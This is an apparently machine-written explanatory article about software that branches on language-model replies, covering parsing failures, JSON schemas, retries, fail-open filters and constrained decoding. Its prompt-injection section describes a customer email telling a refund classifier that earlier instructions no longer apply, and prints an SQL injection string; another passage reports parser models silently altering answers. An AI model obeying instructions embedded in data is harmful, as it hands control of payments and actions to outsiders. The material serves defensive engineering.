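# Free-text model outputs used as control flow in software pipelines

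## What it means for a program to branch on generated text

A large language model takes text and produces more text. In a chat window, a person reads the reply and decides what to do about it. Companies also call models from inside software, which writes the question (the prompt), sends it to the model and uses the reply in its next step, often without anyone reading it. Weber (2024), in *Large Language Models as Software Components*, distinguishes uses in which the software handles the reply as data from those in which the reply determines the software's control flow.

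Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run, including which branch it takes and when it stops. Programmers normally fix it in advance with explicit rules, such as "if the order is less than 30 days old, offer a refund". When a program branches on generated text, its control flow depends on the wording of a model's reply instead of such a rule.

### From tokens to a value the program can test

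A model builds its reply out of tokens, units of text that are often pieces of words. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature setting $T$ concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. The software that runs the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit.

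The same prompt can produce different replies, as *LLMON* (Hind, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out, and every token depends on all the text before it. Suppose a model, asked for a one-word verdict on an email, produces exactly "refund" with probability 0.97, and "Refund.", "I would refund this customer" or a similar phrase with probability 0.03. A person would read all of these as the same answer, but a program that compares the reply with the string "refund" will fail to find a match in about 3 runs out of 100.

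Before a program can act on a string, code called a parser has to turn it into a structure the program can use. For a one-word verdict, a single comparison may be enough. For longer replies, developers often ask for JSON, a common text format for data made of named fields, lists, strings, numbers and true/false values. They also write a schema, a machine-readable description of the output's required fields, types and permitted values. A schema for a support desk might require an "action" field containing one of three words and an "amount" field containing a number. The developer can request the format in the prompt and check the result, or enforce it during generation with constrained decoding, which rules out tokens that would break the format. Output generated without an enforced format is called free text, even if the prompt requested a format.

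The effect of a flawed reply depends on whether a person or a program receives it, as two systems in Weber's sample show. In one, a model turns measurements from a convoy of trucks into reports for engineers, who have to reread a clumsy sentence. In the other, a smartphone assistant named AutoDroid, the model proposes the next operation in an app and the assistant carries it out. A human reader notices when an answer is odd, hedged or about the wrong thing, but a program detects only the problems that someone wrote a check for. Most of the eleven applications Weber examined used the model's output without checking or correcting it, although several parsed it. Weber chose the sample for variety, so it does not give a rate for the industry.

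### A support desk in a few lines

Sorting customer emails is an everyday use of this technique; Anthropic's *Ticket routing* is a guide to building such a system. Here is a small one for an online shop:

```
email  = next_email()

prompt = "You sort emails for an online shop. "
       + "Reply with one word: refund, escalate or close. "
       + "Here is the email: "
       + email.text

reply  = model(prompt)

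if reply == "refund":    pay_back(email.order)
if reply == "escalate":  send_to_staff(email)
if reply == "close":     close_ticket(email)
```

The plus signs join the shop's instructions and the customer's email into a single string. The last three lines both parse the model's reply and decide what to do. If the reply is "Refund." with a capital and a full stop, none of the three tests succeeds, and the email goes unanswered without an error message. The function `pay_back` is a sink, an operation where text has an effect, such as a database query, a shell command or a payment.

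### What the text can decide

In the program above, the programmer wrote all three branches, and the model's reply selects one. A household robot system in Weber's sample works the same way in its simulated environment, where a model receives a description of the scene and a condition, such as whether the microwave is open, and outputs True or False.

The shop could also let the model fill in arguments, the values that an action needs, such as how much to pay back and to which account. This is how tool calls work: the model requests a named function with given arguments. Weber would classify an argument on its own as data. In a system for designing aircraft wing sections, for example, the model extracts parameters from a user's request, but the tools run in a fixed order that the model doesn't affect. This classification is useful for describing architecture but is a poor guide to harm, because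 a payment of 5,000 dollars and a payment of 5 dollars run through the same code.

Sometimes the program executes the generated text. One chatbot in the sample has a model write a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and then runs it on the database. No programmer listed the possible outcomes in advance. What the query can do depends on SQL and on the permissions of the account that runs it.

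Finally, generated text can decide whether a loop continues. AutoDroid calls its model again after every operation, each time with a fresh description of the screen. In *Building effective agents*, Simon Willison relays a distinction that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic draw between workflows, in which developers set the pattern of steps beforehand, and agents, which "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A support agent might look up an order, write to the customer, read the answer and repeat these steps until the model produces the word "done". The customer gets no help if the model produces that word too early, and the shop pays for each further round if it never does.

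All of these decisions can happen immediately or much later. The support program exercises direct control, since it tests the reply as soon as it arrives. Suppose the model also writes a short note into the customer's record, and a billing job scheduled for the following week waives fees for every customer whose note contains the word "goodwill". The note then has delayed control. Whoever wrote the billing job may not know that a model produced the note, and a programmer who looks only for an "if" directly after the model call will miss the later decision. AutoDroid uses delayed control harmlessly. In a preparatory phase, a model writes explanations of an app's screens, and extracts from them later go into the prompts that determine which buttons the assistant presses. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) therefore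 puts memory-write decisions in the same class as decisions to authorize a tool or route a request.

### Why an email can change the verdict

A customer who isn't owed a refund emails a complaint to the shop and adds a sentence below it telling the model that the earlier instructions no longer apply and that the answer is "refund". The program pastes the whole email into the prompt. If the added sentence makes "refund" the most likely continuation, the model will probably produce it, in which case the comparison succeeds and the shop pays.

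This is prompt injection, in which text written by someone other than the developer or user enters a model's input and changes what the model does. Here the user is the shop that runs the program, and the customer is an outsider. Classification programs like this one were among the earliest known cases. *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* describes how the security company Preamble found the problem in classification tasks and privately reported it to OpenAI in May 2022. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name that September, after Riley Goodside had shown that a sentence inside a text to be translated could replace the translation task. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses now lists prompt injection as *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*.

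Sending control signals over the same channel as ordinary content has caused trouble before. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, calls this in-band signalling, a term from telephone engineering. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) recalls that in the 1960s callers could make free calls from AT&T pay phones by playing a 2,600 Hz tone, which a toy whistle from a cereal box could produce. AT&T could change the tones or keep them secret, but the voice line still carried commands. According to Schneier, the lasting fix was a 1980s signalling standard that moved the commands to a channel callers could not reach.

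SQL injection is the closest relative in software. A careless program builds a database query the way the support desk builds its prompt:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
```

A visitor who gives the name `tom' or '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everybody's orders. Parameterized queries remove the flaw:

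```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?"
run(query, [name])
```

The programmer first supplies all the SQL, with a question mark as a placeholder, and then passes the value separately. The database searches for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1` and finds none. According to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a database given this style of query always distinguishes code from data, whatever the visitor types. The method fully protects the values passed this way, but programmers do not always use it, which helps to explain why SQL injection still ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

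### Why a prompt has no placeholder

In 2022, Willison first hoped to fix prompt injection the way parameterized queries fix SQL injection, with an interface that takes instructions and data separately. One GPT-3 model already accepted the two separately, but text in its data slot could still override the instructions. By April 2023, Willison considered a parameterized prompt extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the architectures of the time. A database's grammar prevents a value behind a placeholder from becoming a command, but a model has no such grammar for its prompt. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model only ever predicts the next token from the text so far.

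Developers can still mark the customer's email as data, using delimiters, warnings or the role labels that chat systems put around each message. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these measures as useful but not a hard boundary. Measurements inside models support that view. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models identify the source of a passage by its style, even when the label contradicts it.

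*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds the label into the model's architecture. A model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a standard model gives the word "refund" the same embedding whether the shop or the customer wrote it. ASIDE splits the embedding of every data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The surrounding software decides which tokens count as data, and nothing a customer types can undo the rotation. Averaged across the models tested, all of them fairly small, the attack success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one benchmark and from 45 to 36 percent on another. The attacks that still succeeded are evidence that a model can receive an unforgeable label and still act on the text that carries it.

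Pant and colleagues go further and argue that no mechanism inside a standard model can guarantee that its control decisions depend only on what untrusted text means, and never on how somebody encoded it. One step of their proof imagines an ideal judge who sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and guesses whether it came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the judge's lowest possible error rate is

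$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions never overlap. A distance of 0.9 leaves an error rate of 5 percent. For raw embeddings the overlap is obvious, since instructions and emails share words such as "the". For the deeper layers, where the model has already mixed in the context, the paper assumes an overlap and does not derive one, although Pant and colleagues state that their main impossibility result does not require this assumption. The proof also exempts systems in which separate code outside the model authorizes the actions.

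Writers disagree about how much a partial defence is worth. Willison (2025) rejects the argument that a 99 percent solution is good enough because no security fix is perfect, since parameterized queries, used correctly, stop SQL injection every time. David C advises treating the remaining risk as permanent, reducing its likelihood and impact, and keeping models out of systems that cannot tolerate it. The two positions are closer than they look, because the value of a partial defence depends on what it protects. A filter that prevents most emails from landing in the wrong staff queue is useful, since each remaining error wastes only a few minutes. A filter in front of `pay_back` offers less protection, because an attacker whose email is blocked can try again with a different one.

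Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not fully protect the shop from hostile data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that such data can still do damage, for example through a tool's arguments, when the model follows none of the instructions in it. Emails to the support desk are meant to influence the verdict, so a customer who falsely writes that the parcel arrived broken may get a refund without injecting any instructions. Databases have a similar problem. OWASP warns that an attacker can swap one legal value for another that the application is allowed to access but the attacker is not, and recommends giving each account as few privileges as possible.

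The shop has two questions to answer about its program, and they require different work. The first is whether the program will interpret the model's output correctly, so that "Refund." and "refund" lead to the same branch and an unreadable reply leads to a safe one. The second is whether the shop should let the output determine the branch, given that a stranger wrote part of the model's input.

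## How reading free text fails without an attacker

Even if every customer of the online shop is honest, the support desk's program can misread the model's reply. It may miss a verdict that the reply contains, leaving the email unanswered, or find a verdict that the reply did not give and act on it without any error message.

### Searching a reply for the verdict

Programmers often replace the exact comparison with a search for the word anywhere in the reply:

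```
if "refund" in reply.lower():  pay_back(email.order)
```

A case-insensitive search for "refund" accepts "Refund.", "REFUND" and "I would refund this customer". It also accepts "This is not a refund request", so the shop pays a customer whom the model had turned down. It misses "Reimburse the customer", so a customer whom the model had approved gets no refund.

A regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, can be stricter. The programmer asks the model to finish with a fixed phrase, such as "The answer is refund", and reads only what follows the phrase, which works only if the model writes it. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) counted how often six Qwen models wrote the required phrase on three reasoning tasks. Between 22 and 100 percent of the replies were readable, depending on the model and the task. Larger models were not always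 more reliable. Qwen3-8B reached 100 percent on school mathematics but 68 percent on puzzles about swapped objects, where the smaller Qwen3-4B reached 97 percent.

Programmers then add fallback patterns for replies without the phrase. *ABCD* (2026) describes the patterns in the standard scoring code for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with options from A to J. If the code finds neither "answer is" nor "Answer:", it takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J. "I" is also an English word, so the code reads a reply ending "I cannot tell" as choosing option I. The pattern in *DiversityMedQA* (2024) skips that letter.

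Reading only the last line or the last number fails when the model adds something after its answer, such as "Let me know if you need anything else." *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (2024) reports that taking the last number worked for most replies that lacked the requested phrase, but sometimes picked the wrong number, so the researchers had to check by hand. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter rule for multiple-choice answers, accepting an answer only if the pattern matches exactly once. This rule misreads fewer replies but leaves more unread, which is usually better for the shop because a member of staff can handle an unread reply.

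Researchers who score models on mathematics have the same reading problem, but they can measure the reader's errors because they know the right answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 known answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four answer-checking programs. The programs accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites. For one program, spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures. Another allowed a relative error of 0.01 percent, so it accepted some wrong answers, such as 10,001 when the answer was 10,000.

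Real replies contain these variations at different rates, so Xin's figures show where the programs are weak, not how often they fail in use. Two other results come closer to measuring the failure rate. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers marked 14 percent of correct answers as wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite an audit in which 38.5 percent of about 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

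### A second model as the reader

A second model can recognise "Reimburse the customer" as a refund without a list of synonyms, but it may answer the original question itself instead of extracting the first model's answer. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024), ChatGPT sometimes did this when asked to extract the chosen letter from other models' replies to exam questions. Its extractions were right 66.4 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for a script of hand-written rules.

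Newer models are better at this. Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as a parser and obtained readable answers in 87 to 100 percent of cases. But when they examined the logs of an earlier experiment by other researchers, they found parser models correcting answers. In one task, the first model had to join the last letters of several words. It often got this wrong by putting hyphens or spaces between the letters, and the parser model removed them. The corrected answers then counted toward the first model's accuracy score.

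At the support desk, a parser model that receives both the email and the reply "refund" might return "close" because it judges the order too old. That may be the better decision, but the parser wasn't meant to decide anything, and the shop's log would attribute the decision to the wrong model. The parser's output is also free text. In the same logs, parser models sometimes introduced the extracted diagnosis with conversational text that the program had to remove.

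### Asking for JSON in the prompt

If the shop asks for JSON, its program can read just the "action" field, so the word "refund" in an explanation no longer triggers a payment. If the shop requests this format only in the prompt, several new failures are possible.

The model may write "Here is the JSON you asked for:" above the data, or wrap the data in a code fence, the lines of three backticks that mark code in chat messages. It may leave out the "amount" field, or write "50 dollars" where the program needs a number. Wrong types can also cause silent errors. If the model puts "false" in quotation marks, the parser produces a string, and Python and JavaScript treat any non-empty string as true in an "if" test. A field named "refund_due" with that value would trigger a refund. The reply may also reach its length limit before the closing brace, and a strict parser will reject it.

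*Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) documents such failures in a study of 100 open-source applications as they stood in May 2024. In 26, the model's output did not fit what the rest of the program needed, and in 36 the model produced unnecessary output, such as long additions to a short answer. Poor error handling stopped 10 applications. The study also gives a figure of 83 percent for missing checks on the text going into the model. In h2oGPT, a document-processing application, GPT-3 sometimes wrote a tuple, a list-like Python format, instead of JSON, which crashed the decoder. Other replies decoded properly but lacked a key or had a timestamp in the wrong format.

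For recent models, the most detailed evidence comes from Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*. Verma ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through a three-step program that extracted names from a question's source material, collected facts about them and wrote an answer. Each step had its own schema, which the prompt included, and Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, validated each reply. The prompt stated every rule except one, a required pattern for some identifiers in the last step. After a failure, the program sent the error message back and tried again, up to three more times. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed:

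| Class of failure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| JSON inside a code fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| Value outside its length limits | 263 | 23.4% |
| Value that does not match a required pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| The schema itself in place of an answer | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value outside a fixed list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Other unreadable JSON | 1 | 0.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for 878 of the failures and most of the fences, so the shares mainly describe that model. Haiku failed on 66.1 percent of its attempts, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 3.5 percent. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed at similar rates, between 13.6 and 16 percent, but their most common failures differed. GPT-4o most often returned the schema, GPT-4o mini broke the required pattern for identifiers, and Sonnet 4.6 wrote too much.

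Removing the backtick fence around a reply takes one line of code, but when Verma stripped the fences from the 681 fenced replies, only 48 percent passed validation. Nearly all the others contained text that was too long. A strict parser had not detected this because it stopped at the backticks.

Some of the length failures were due more to the schema than to the model. Eight of Sonnet 4.6's failures were notes of 251 to 315 characters in a field limited to 250. When Verma checked the same 178 stored replies against a schema with higher limits, failures fell from 28 to 10. The shop should find out whether a short limit serves a purpose, such as fitting a database column, before it treats every violation as the model's error.

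Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and GPT-4o for comparison. They counted an answer as usable only if it was both correct and valid JSON. Without any instructions about format, the models solved 77 to 85 percent of a set of school mathematics problems but, as expected, gave no usable answers. With a simple request for JSON, usable answers rose to 74.3 percent for Qwen 2.5 and 44.4 percent for Llama 3.1, but stayed at zero for Gemma 2 and GPT-4o because both models put a fence around every reply. Inside the fences, 88.4 percent of Gemma's answers and 95.7 percent of GPT-4o's were correct. The schema had only two fields and no length limits, which probably explains why the fences hid far fewer errors than in Verma's study.

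Better prompts help considerably. When Galeone and colleagues had another model repeatedly rewrite the prompt in response to observed failures, usable answers rose to 84–87 percent for the small models and 95.2 percent for GPT-4o. But a change that improves one task can harm another. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general rules to the prompts for Qwen 2.5. Valid JSON extractions rose from 4 to 22 out of 30, but passes on a task that required answers with source citations fell from 26 to 9 out of 30.

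A parser can also stop working when nobody has changed the program. Commey notes that providers sometimes update a model without changing its version name. Even an announced upgrade can break a working parser. In Verma's data, Sonnet 4.6 never used a code fence in 502 attempts, while fences caused 61.2 percent of the failures of its successor, Sonnet 5. The two models ran with different sampling settings, so the model version may not explain the whole difference, but anyone who made the same switch would still have had to handle the fences.

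### Many steps and repeated tries

A small failure rate grows quickly when a program reads one reply after another. If each reply is readable with probability $p$, and failures are independent, then all $n$ replies are readable with probability

$$P(\text{all readable}) = p^n$$

If each step succeeds with probability $p = 0.99$, a run of 50 steps succeeds about 61 percent of the time. With $p = 0.93$, a run of ten steps succeeds about 48 percent of the time. Allowing three tries per step raises that rate if the tries are independent. The chance that all three fail at $p = 0.93$ is $0.07^3$, or about 0.0003, so each step succeeds 99.97 percent of the time and all ten succeed in more than 99 percent of runs.

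However, tries on the same email are not independent, because the program sends the same text to the same model, and whatever made the first reply unreadable is usually still there. Suppose that 6 percent of emails always produce an unreadable reply, perhaps because they are very long or fit none of the three labels, and that the other 94 percent produce one about 1 percent of the time. The average failure rate is still 7 percent, but three tries now succeed for only 94 percent of emails, because retrying doesn't help the 6 percent that always fail.

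Because of the same clustering, $p^n$ underestimates the share of runs that succeed. If 7 percent of emails are unreadable at every step and the others never are, 93 percent of ten-step runs succeed. To predict either number, the shop has to know how failures are distributed over its emails as well as how often they occur.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this clustering for programs that check mathematical answers. A small Qwen model answered each of 24,998 problems eight times, and the checker's errors on the same problem had a correlation $\rho$ of 0.53. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent observations:

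$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

Eight replies to one problem therefore give about as much information for estimating an error rate as 1.7 replies to separate problems. Xin points out that part of the correlation may arise because some problems are harder than others. That matters for explaining the errors, but retries fail on a difficult input whatever made it difficult.

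Retrying whole tasks also helps less than it would if each try were independent. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) reports that the programming agent USEagent solved 33.2 percent of its tasks on the first try and 49.5 percent within five fresh tries, whereas independent tries would be expected to solve 86.7 percent. These failures were wrong code rather than unreadable replies, but the same calculation applies to both.

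Retries can help even when a model rarely succeeds on the first try. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), one small model solved 8 percent of a set of three-digit additions in base 7 on the first try and 98 percent within 32 tries. It solved no multiplications of seven or more digits, however often it tried.

Retries also work better if each one gives the model new information. None of Haiku's 475 first replies in Verma's study passed validation, because all had fences. After the program returned the error message, 240 passed on the second attempt, and a total of 451 passed eventually. The other 24 still had a field over a length limit on their last attempt. That field had been too long from the start, but the error message for a fenced reply reported only that the JSON was unreadable. By the time the model received the message about length, it had one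 or two attempts left. Verma suggests removing the fence before composing the message, but did not test whether this reduces retries.

### What the repairs change

Developers wrote repair code to handle these failures. *A Layered Architecture for Developing and Enhancing Capabilities* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) traces the history of this code in LangChain, a widely used framework for building applications on language models. LangChain first offered parsers for structured data and for lists, along with prompts that requested those formats. It later added two parsers that retry a failed request and one, OutputFixingParser, that asks a model to repair the text. The code grew from 80 lines to more than a thousand but still could not guarantee a parseable result. Guaranteeing one required constrained decoding, which controls generation itself.

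Each kind of repair can change the decision along with the format. Suppose a model answers a confusing email with "unclear" 60 percent of the time, "escalate" 30 percent and "refund" 10 percent. A program that accepts only "escalate" or "refund" and retries until it gets one will end with "refund" 25 percent of the time, because it discards every reply in which the model expressed doubt. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of how well models imitate random sampling, likewise treats a refusal as a failed reply and asks again, up to five times. This is reasonable in a benchmark that needs valid samples, but at a support desk "unclear" may be the most useful answer the model could give, so the program should accept it as a label.

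LangChain's fixing parser gives the repairing model the faulty output, the error and the format instructions, but not the original prompt. If the output lacks an amount, the repairing model cannot look it up in the customer's email, so any number it adds is invented, and the result then passes validation.

Tolerant JSON readers repair malformed output with rules instead of a model, removing code fences, adding missing quotation marks and closing open braces. If the length limit cuts off a refund of 1,250 dollars after "12", a strict parser rejects the fragment, but a tolerant one may close the brace and return an amount of 12. Model providers report why generation stopped with each reply, and the program should check that reason before attempting a repair.

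Validators make smaller changes of the same sort. In its default mode, which Verma used, Pydantic converts the string "500" into the number 500 and ignores fields that are not in the schema. The conversion is usually harmless, but ignoring fields is riskier because a model may use an extra field to report that the customer has withdrawn the request. Verma recorded no type errors, but in this mode a number in quotation marks would not have counted as one.

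### Unreadable verdicts from judges and filters

Many systems use a model to check something before another part of the program acts. The shop might add a fraud filter that asks, "Is this claim suspicious? Answer yes or no." The programmer can write the test in two ways:

```
if reply != "yes":  pay_back(email.order)    # version 1
if reply == "no":   pay_back(email.order)    # version 2
```

Both versions behave the same as long as the model writes exactly "yes" or "no". If the model writes "Yes." or the connection breaks and the reply is empty, version 1 pays and version 2 doesn't. Version 1 fails open, meaning it goes ahead with the action when the output is unreadable. Version 2 fails closed, meaning it refuses. A programmer can easily make this choice without noticing.

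*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that tries to stop programming assistants from sending out confidential data. It blocks the message if the model takes longer than ten seconds, the connection fails, the reply isn't valid JSON, or the decision isn't one of the permitted values. The paper's reason is that leaked data cannot be recovered, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a service with the opposite default, which approves or denies the actions of AI agents. If the service doesn't answer, the default setting lets the action run and records an alert. The documentation recommends blocking the action instead for every role whose rules the service is supposed to enforce, but customers have to select that setting.

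Failing closed means that staff must review the claims the software holds back. With 1,000 refund claims a day and 93 percent of verdicts readable, version 2 holds back 70 claims a day, most of them presumably honest. Version 1 pays those 70 claims unchecked. The 70 claims are unlikely to be a random sample. If unusual emails tend to produce unusual replies, a filter that fails open skips many of the claims that most need a check.

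A third possibility is to substitute a default label, which is common in systems that score or count things. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a comparison of small models on mathematics, records "extraction failure" separately from "wrong answer" but counts both as incorrect in its accuracy scores. The separate record lets a reader see how much of a low score comes from unreadable replies. Without it, a reader could miss that most of the results are defaults. *aipsy-judge* (2026) tested open models as judges of chatbot safety and found that only 22 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts were readable. A program that replaced the rest with "safe" would have supplied 78 percent of the verdicts itself.

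An error in the reading code can produce an equally misleading total. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) reports on a filter that blocks almost everything but had a measured block rate of zero. The filter put two line breaks before its verdict, so the code read the wrong position. If the shop counts unreadable replies separately from "yes" and "no", it may notice such a fault before it trusts the filter with payments.

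## How constrained decoding forces output into a format

The shop's program receives output with code fences, synonyms and missing fields because the model can produce any token at any step. Constrained decoding allows only tokens that fit the required format during generation, so "Refund." with a capital letter never appears.

### Prompt, JSON mode and strict enforcement

If the developer only puts the support desk's schema, with its "action" and "amount" fields, in the prompt, all the failures Verma counted can still occur. JSON mode, which some providers offer, produces valid JSON, but the JSON can have any shape. It would allow `{"verdict": "pay the customer"}`, even though the program doesn't use a "verdict" field. Strict enforcement derives the constraint from the schema, which rules out "verdict" and any action other than the three labels.

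OpenAI offered JSON mode first and added strict enforcement in August 2024 (*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, 2024). OpenAI's current guide, *structured outputs*, recommends the strict version wherever the model supports it. All three settings can return the same reply to an easy email, so a developer can't tell which one is active from a few successful tests.

### One token at a time

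Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, give the loop at the centre of constrained decoding. In simplified form it looks like this:

```
rules = compile(schema)
text  = ""

loop:
    p = model(prompt + text)       # one probability per token
    m = rules.permitted(text)      # 1 or 0 per token
    q = p * m / sum(p * m)
    t = draw(q)
    if t == END: stop
    text = text + t
```

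The list of ones and zeros, `m`, is the mask. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* defines it exactly: the 2026 paper permits a token $v$ after the text $x$ if some continuation $y$ exists for which $xvy$ is a complete valid output. A token that looks harmless but leads to a dead end therefore gets a zero. The software then sets the probabilities of the forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the others until they add up to 1:

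$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)\,m(t)}{\sum_s p(s)\,m(s)}$$

In practice, engines usually set the score $z_i$ that the model computes for each forbidden token to minus infinity before converting the scores to probabilities. Forbidden tokens then have a probability of zero, and the permitted tokens keep their probabilities relative to one another (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024, *XGrammar*).

For the original one-word version of the support desk, the permitted outputs are "refund", "escalate" and "close". Suppose the model assigns these probabilities to the first token of its reply:

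| Token | $p$ | $m$ | $p'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.50 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Refund | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| esc | 0.20 | 1 | 0.25 |
| close | 0.10 | 1 | 0.125 |
| I | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

The permitted tokens' probabilities add up to 0.80, and dividing each by 0.80 gives the last column. "Esc" is permitted because "escalate" begins with it. If the software draws "esc", the next mask permits only tokens that match the start or all of the remaining letters, "alate". If it draws "refund", the next mask permits only the end marker, which gets probability 1 even if a full stop would have been more likely without the mask. The reply is then exactly "refund", so the program's comparison succeeds.

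The mask depends on a token's spelling, not its meaning. The capitalized "Refund" had 12 percent of the probability, and the formula shared it among all three labels instead of adding it to "refund". The effect would be worse if the probabilities of the two spellings were swapped. The lowercase "refund" would then have 12 percent out of a permitted total of 42 percent, which the formula would raise to 29 percent, behind "escalate" with 48 percent. The model would have put 62 percent of its probability on a refund across the two spellings, but the shop would most often escalate.

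Listing the labels in the prompt exactly as the schema spells them makes this less likely. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the current guide to strict enforcement for Claude models, describes an extra, automatically added system prompt that explains the expected format.

The mask also redistributes the 8 percent probability of "I", which might have led to "I am not sure", among the permitted tokens. As with retries, the output can indicate doubt only if "unclear" is a permitted value.

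### Automata for flat formats, grammars for nested ones

To compute the mask, the engine must track how far the text has progressed through the format. For a short list of labels, it can use a finite automaton, which is a fixed set of states connected by transitions labeled with characters. For the label "refund", "r" leads from the start state to a state where only "e" can follow, and so on until "d" leads to an accepting state, where the output may end. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and dead if none does. The mask permits only tokens whose characters lead from the current state to a live state.

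*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023), the paper behind the Outlines library, gives an example of a decimal number format with a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the mask blocks only "A". If the model produces ".2", the number has its decimal point, so the mask also blocks "." and ".2", leaving "42" and "1". If the model produces "1" instead, a decimal point may still follow, so the mask doesn't change.

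Any regular expression without extensions such as back-references can be turned into a finite automaton, but JSON as a whole cannot. A JSON list may contain lists, which may contain further lists, and an automaton with a fixed number of states cannot count an unlimited number of open brackets. A context-free grammar can describe this nesting because its rules may refer to each other in a circle:

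```
value ::= string | list
list  ::= "[" "]"  |  "[" value ("," value)* "]"
```

An engine follows such a grammar with a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton plus a stack, where items can be added or removed only at the top. When one rule calls another, the engine adds the place to resume to the stack, then removes it when the inner rule is complete. After the text `[["a"`, the stack records two open lists. The mask permits a closing bracket but forbids the end marker until both lists are closed.

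OpenAI chose context-free grammars for this reason. One of its examples describes a web page built from elements, each with a list of "children" that are also elements. The support desk's schema has no such recursion, so a finite automaton can handle it.

### Tokens that cross the boundaries

Grammars consist of symbols such as a name, a number or a closing bracket, but a model's tokens do not follow these divisions. A single token may end a string, close the object around it and add a comma, or it may contain only part of a word.

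Willard and Louf use a line of Python code, "def foo(): pass", to show that tokens don't always line up with the symbols of a grammar. A model might produce the line in the pieces "d", "ef", " f", "oo(" and so on. After "def f", an ordinary parser would report a complete function name, "f". The engine has to allow for the next token lengthening the name, opening the bracket after it, or doing both, as "oo(" does. Dong and colleagues report that Outlines, in its grammar mode, checked only the most recent symbol and could therefore mishandle a token that spans several. Some tokens contain only part of a character, such as an accented letter, so XGrammar works with bytes instead of characters.

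The mask can also change in the middle of a word. In OpenAI's example of an object with one field named "value", the model can start with `{` or `{"`, but it can't produce a brace once the text reads `{"val`.

### Computing the mask fast enough

The simplest engine tests every token in the vocabulary before sampling each output token. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and Llama 3.1 has about 128,000. Testing them all can take longer than running the model.

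Outlines does most of this work before generation. For each state of the automaton, it checks every token in the vocabulary and stores those the automaton allows. During generation, the engine looks up the current state in the resulting table. The average time for this lookup does not grow with the size of the vocabulary.

A pushdown automaton has no complete table of this kind, because its stack can grow without limit. XGrammar handles this by separating out the tokens that can't be checked without the whole stack. Inside a string, the token "abc" is permitted whatever surrounds the string. A token made of a quotation mark and a closing bracket ends the string and closes a list, so it is permitted only if the string is in a list. For Llama 3.1 and the JSON grammar, Dong and colleagues found that only 1,134 of the 128,000 tokens required the stack. They reduced these to 120 by working out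 in advance what can follow each rule. XGrammar checks the tokens that still require the stack during generation and uses stored answers for the rest.

This and simplifications to the automaton cut the average time to compute one mask from 65.8 milliseconds to 0.018. XGrammar also computes the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model. With one request at a time, Llama 3.1 8B took 6.2 milliseconds per token without the constraint and 6.3 with it.

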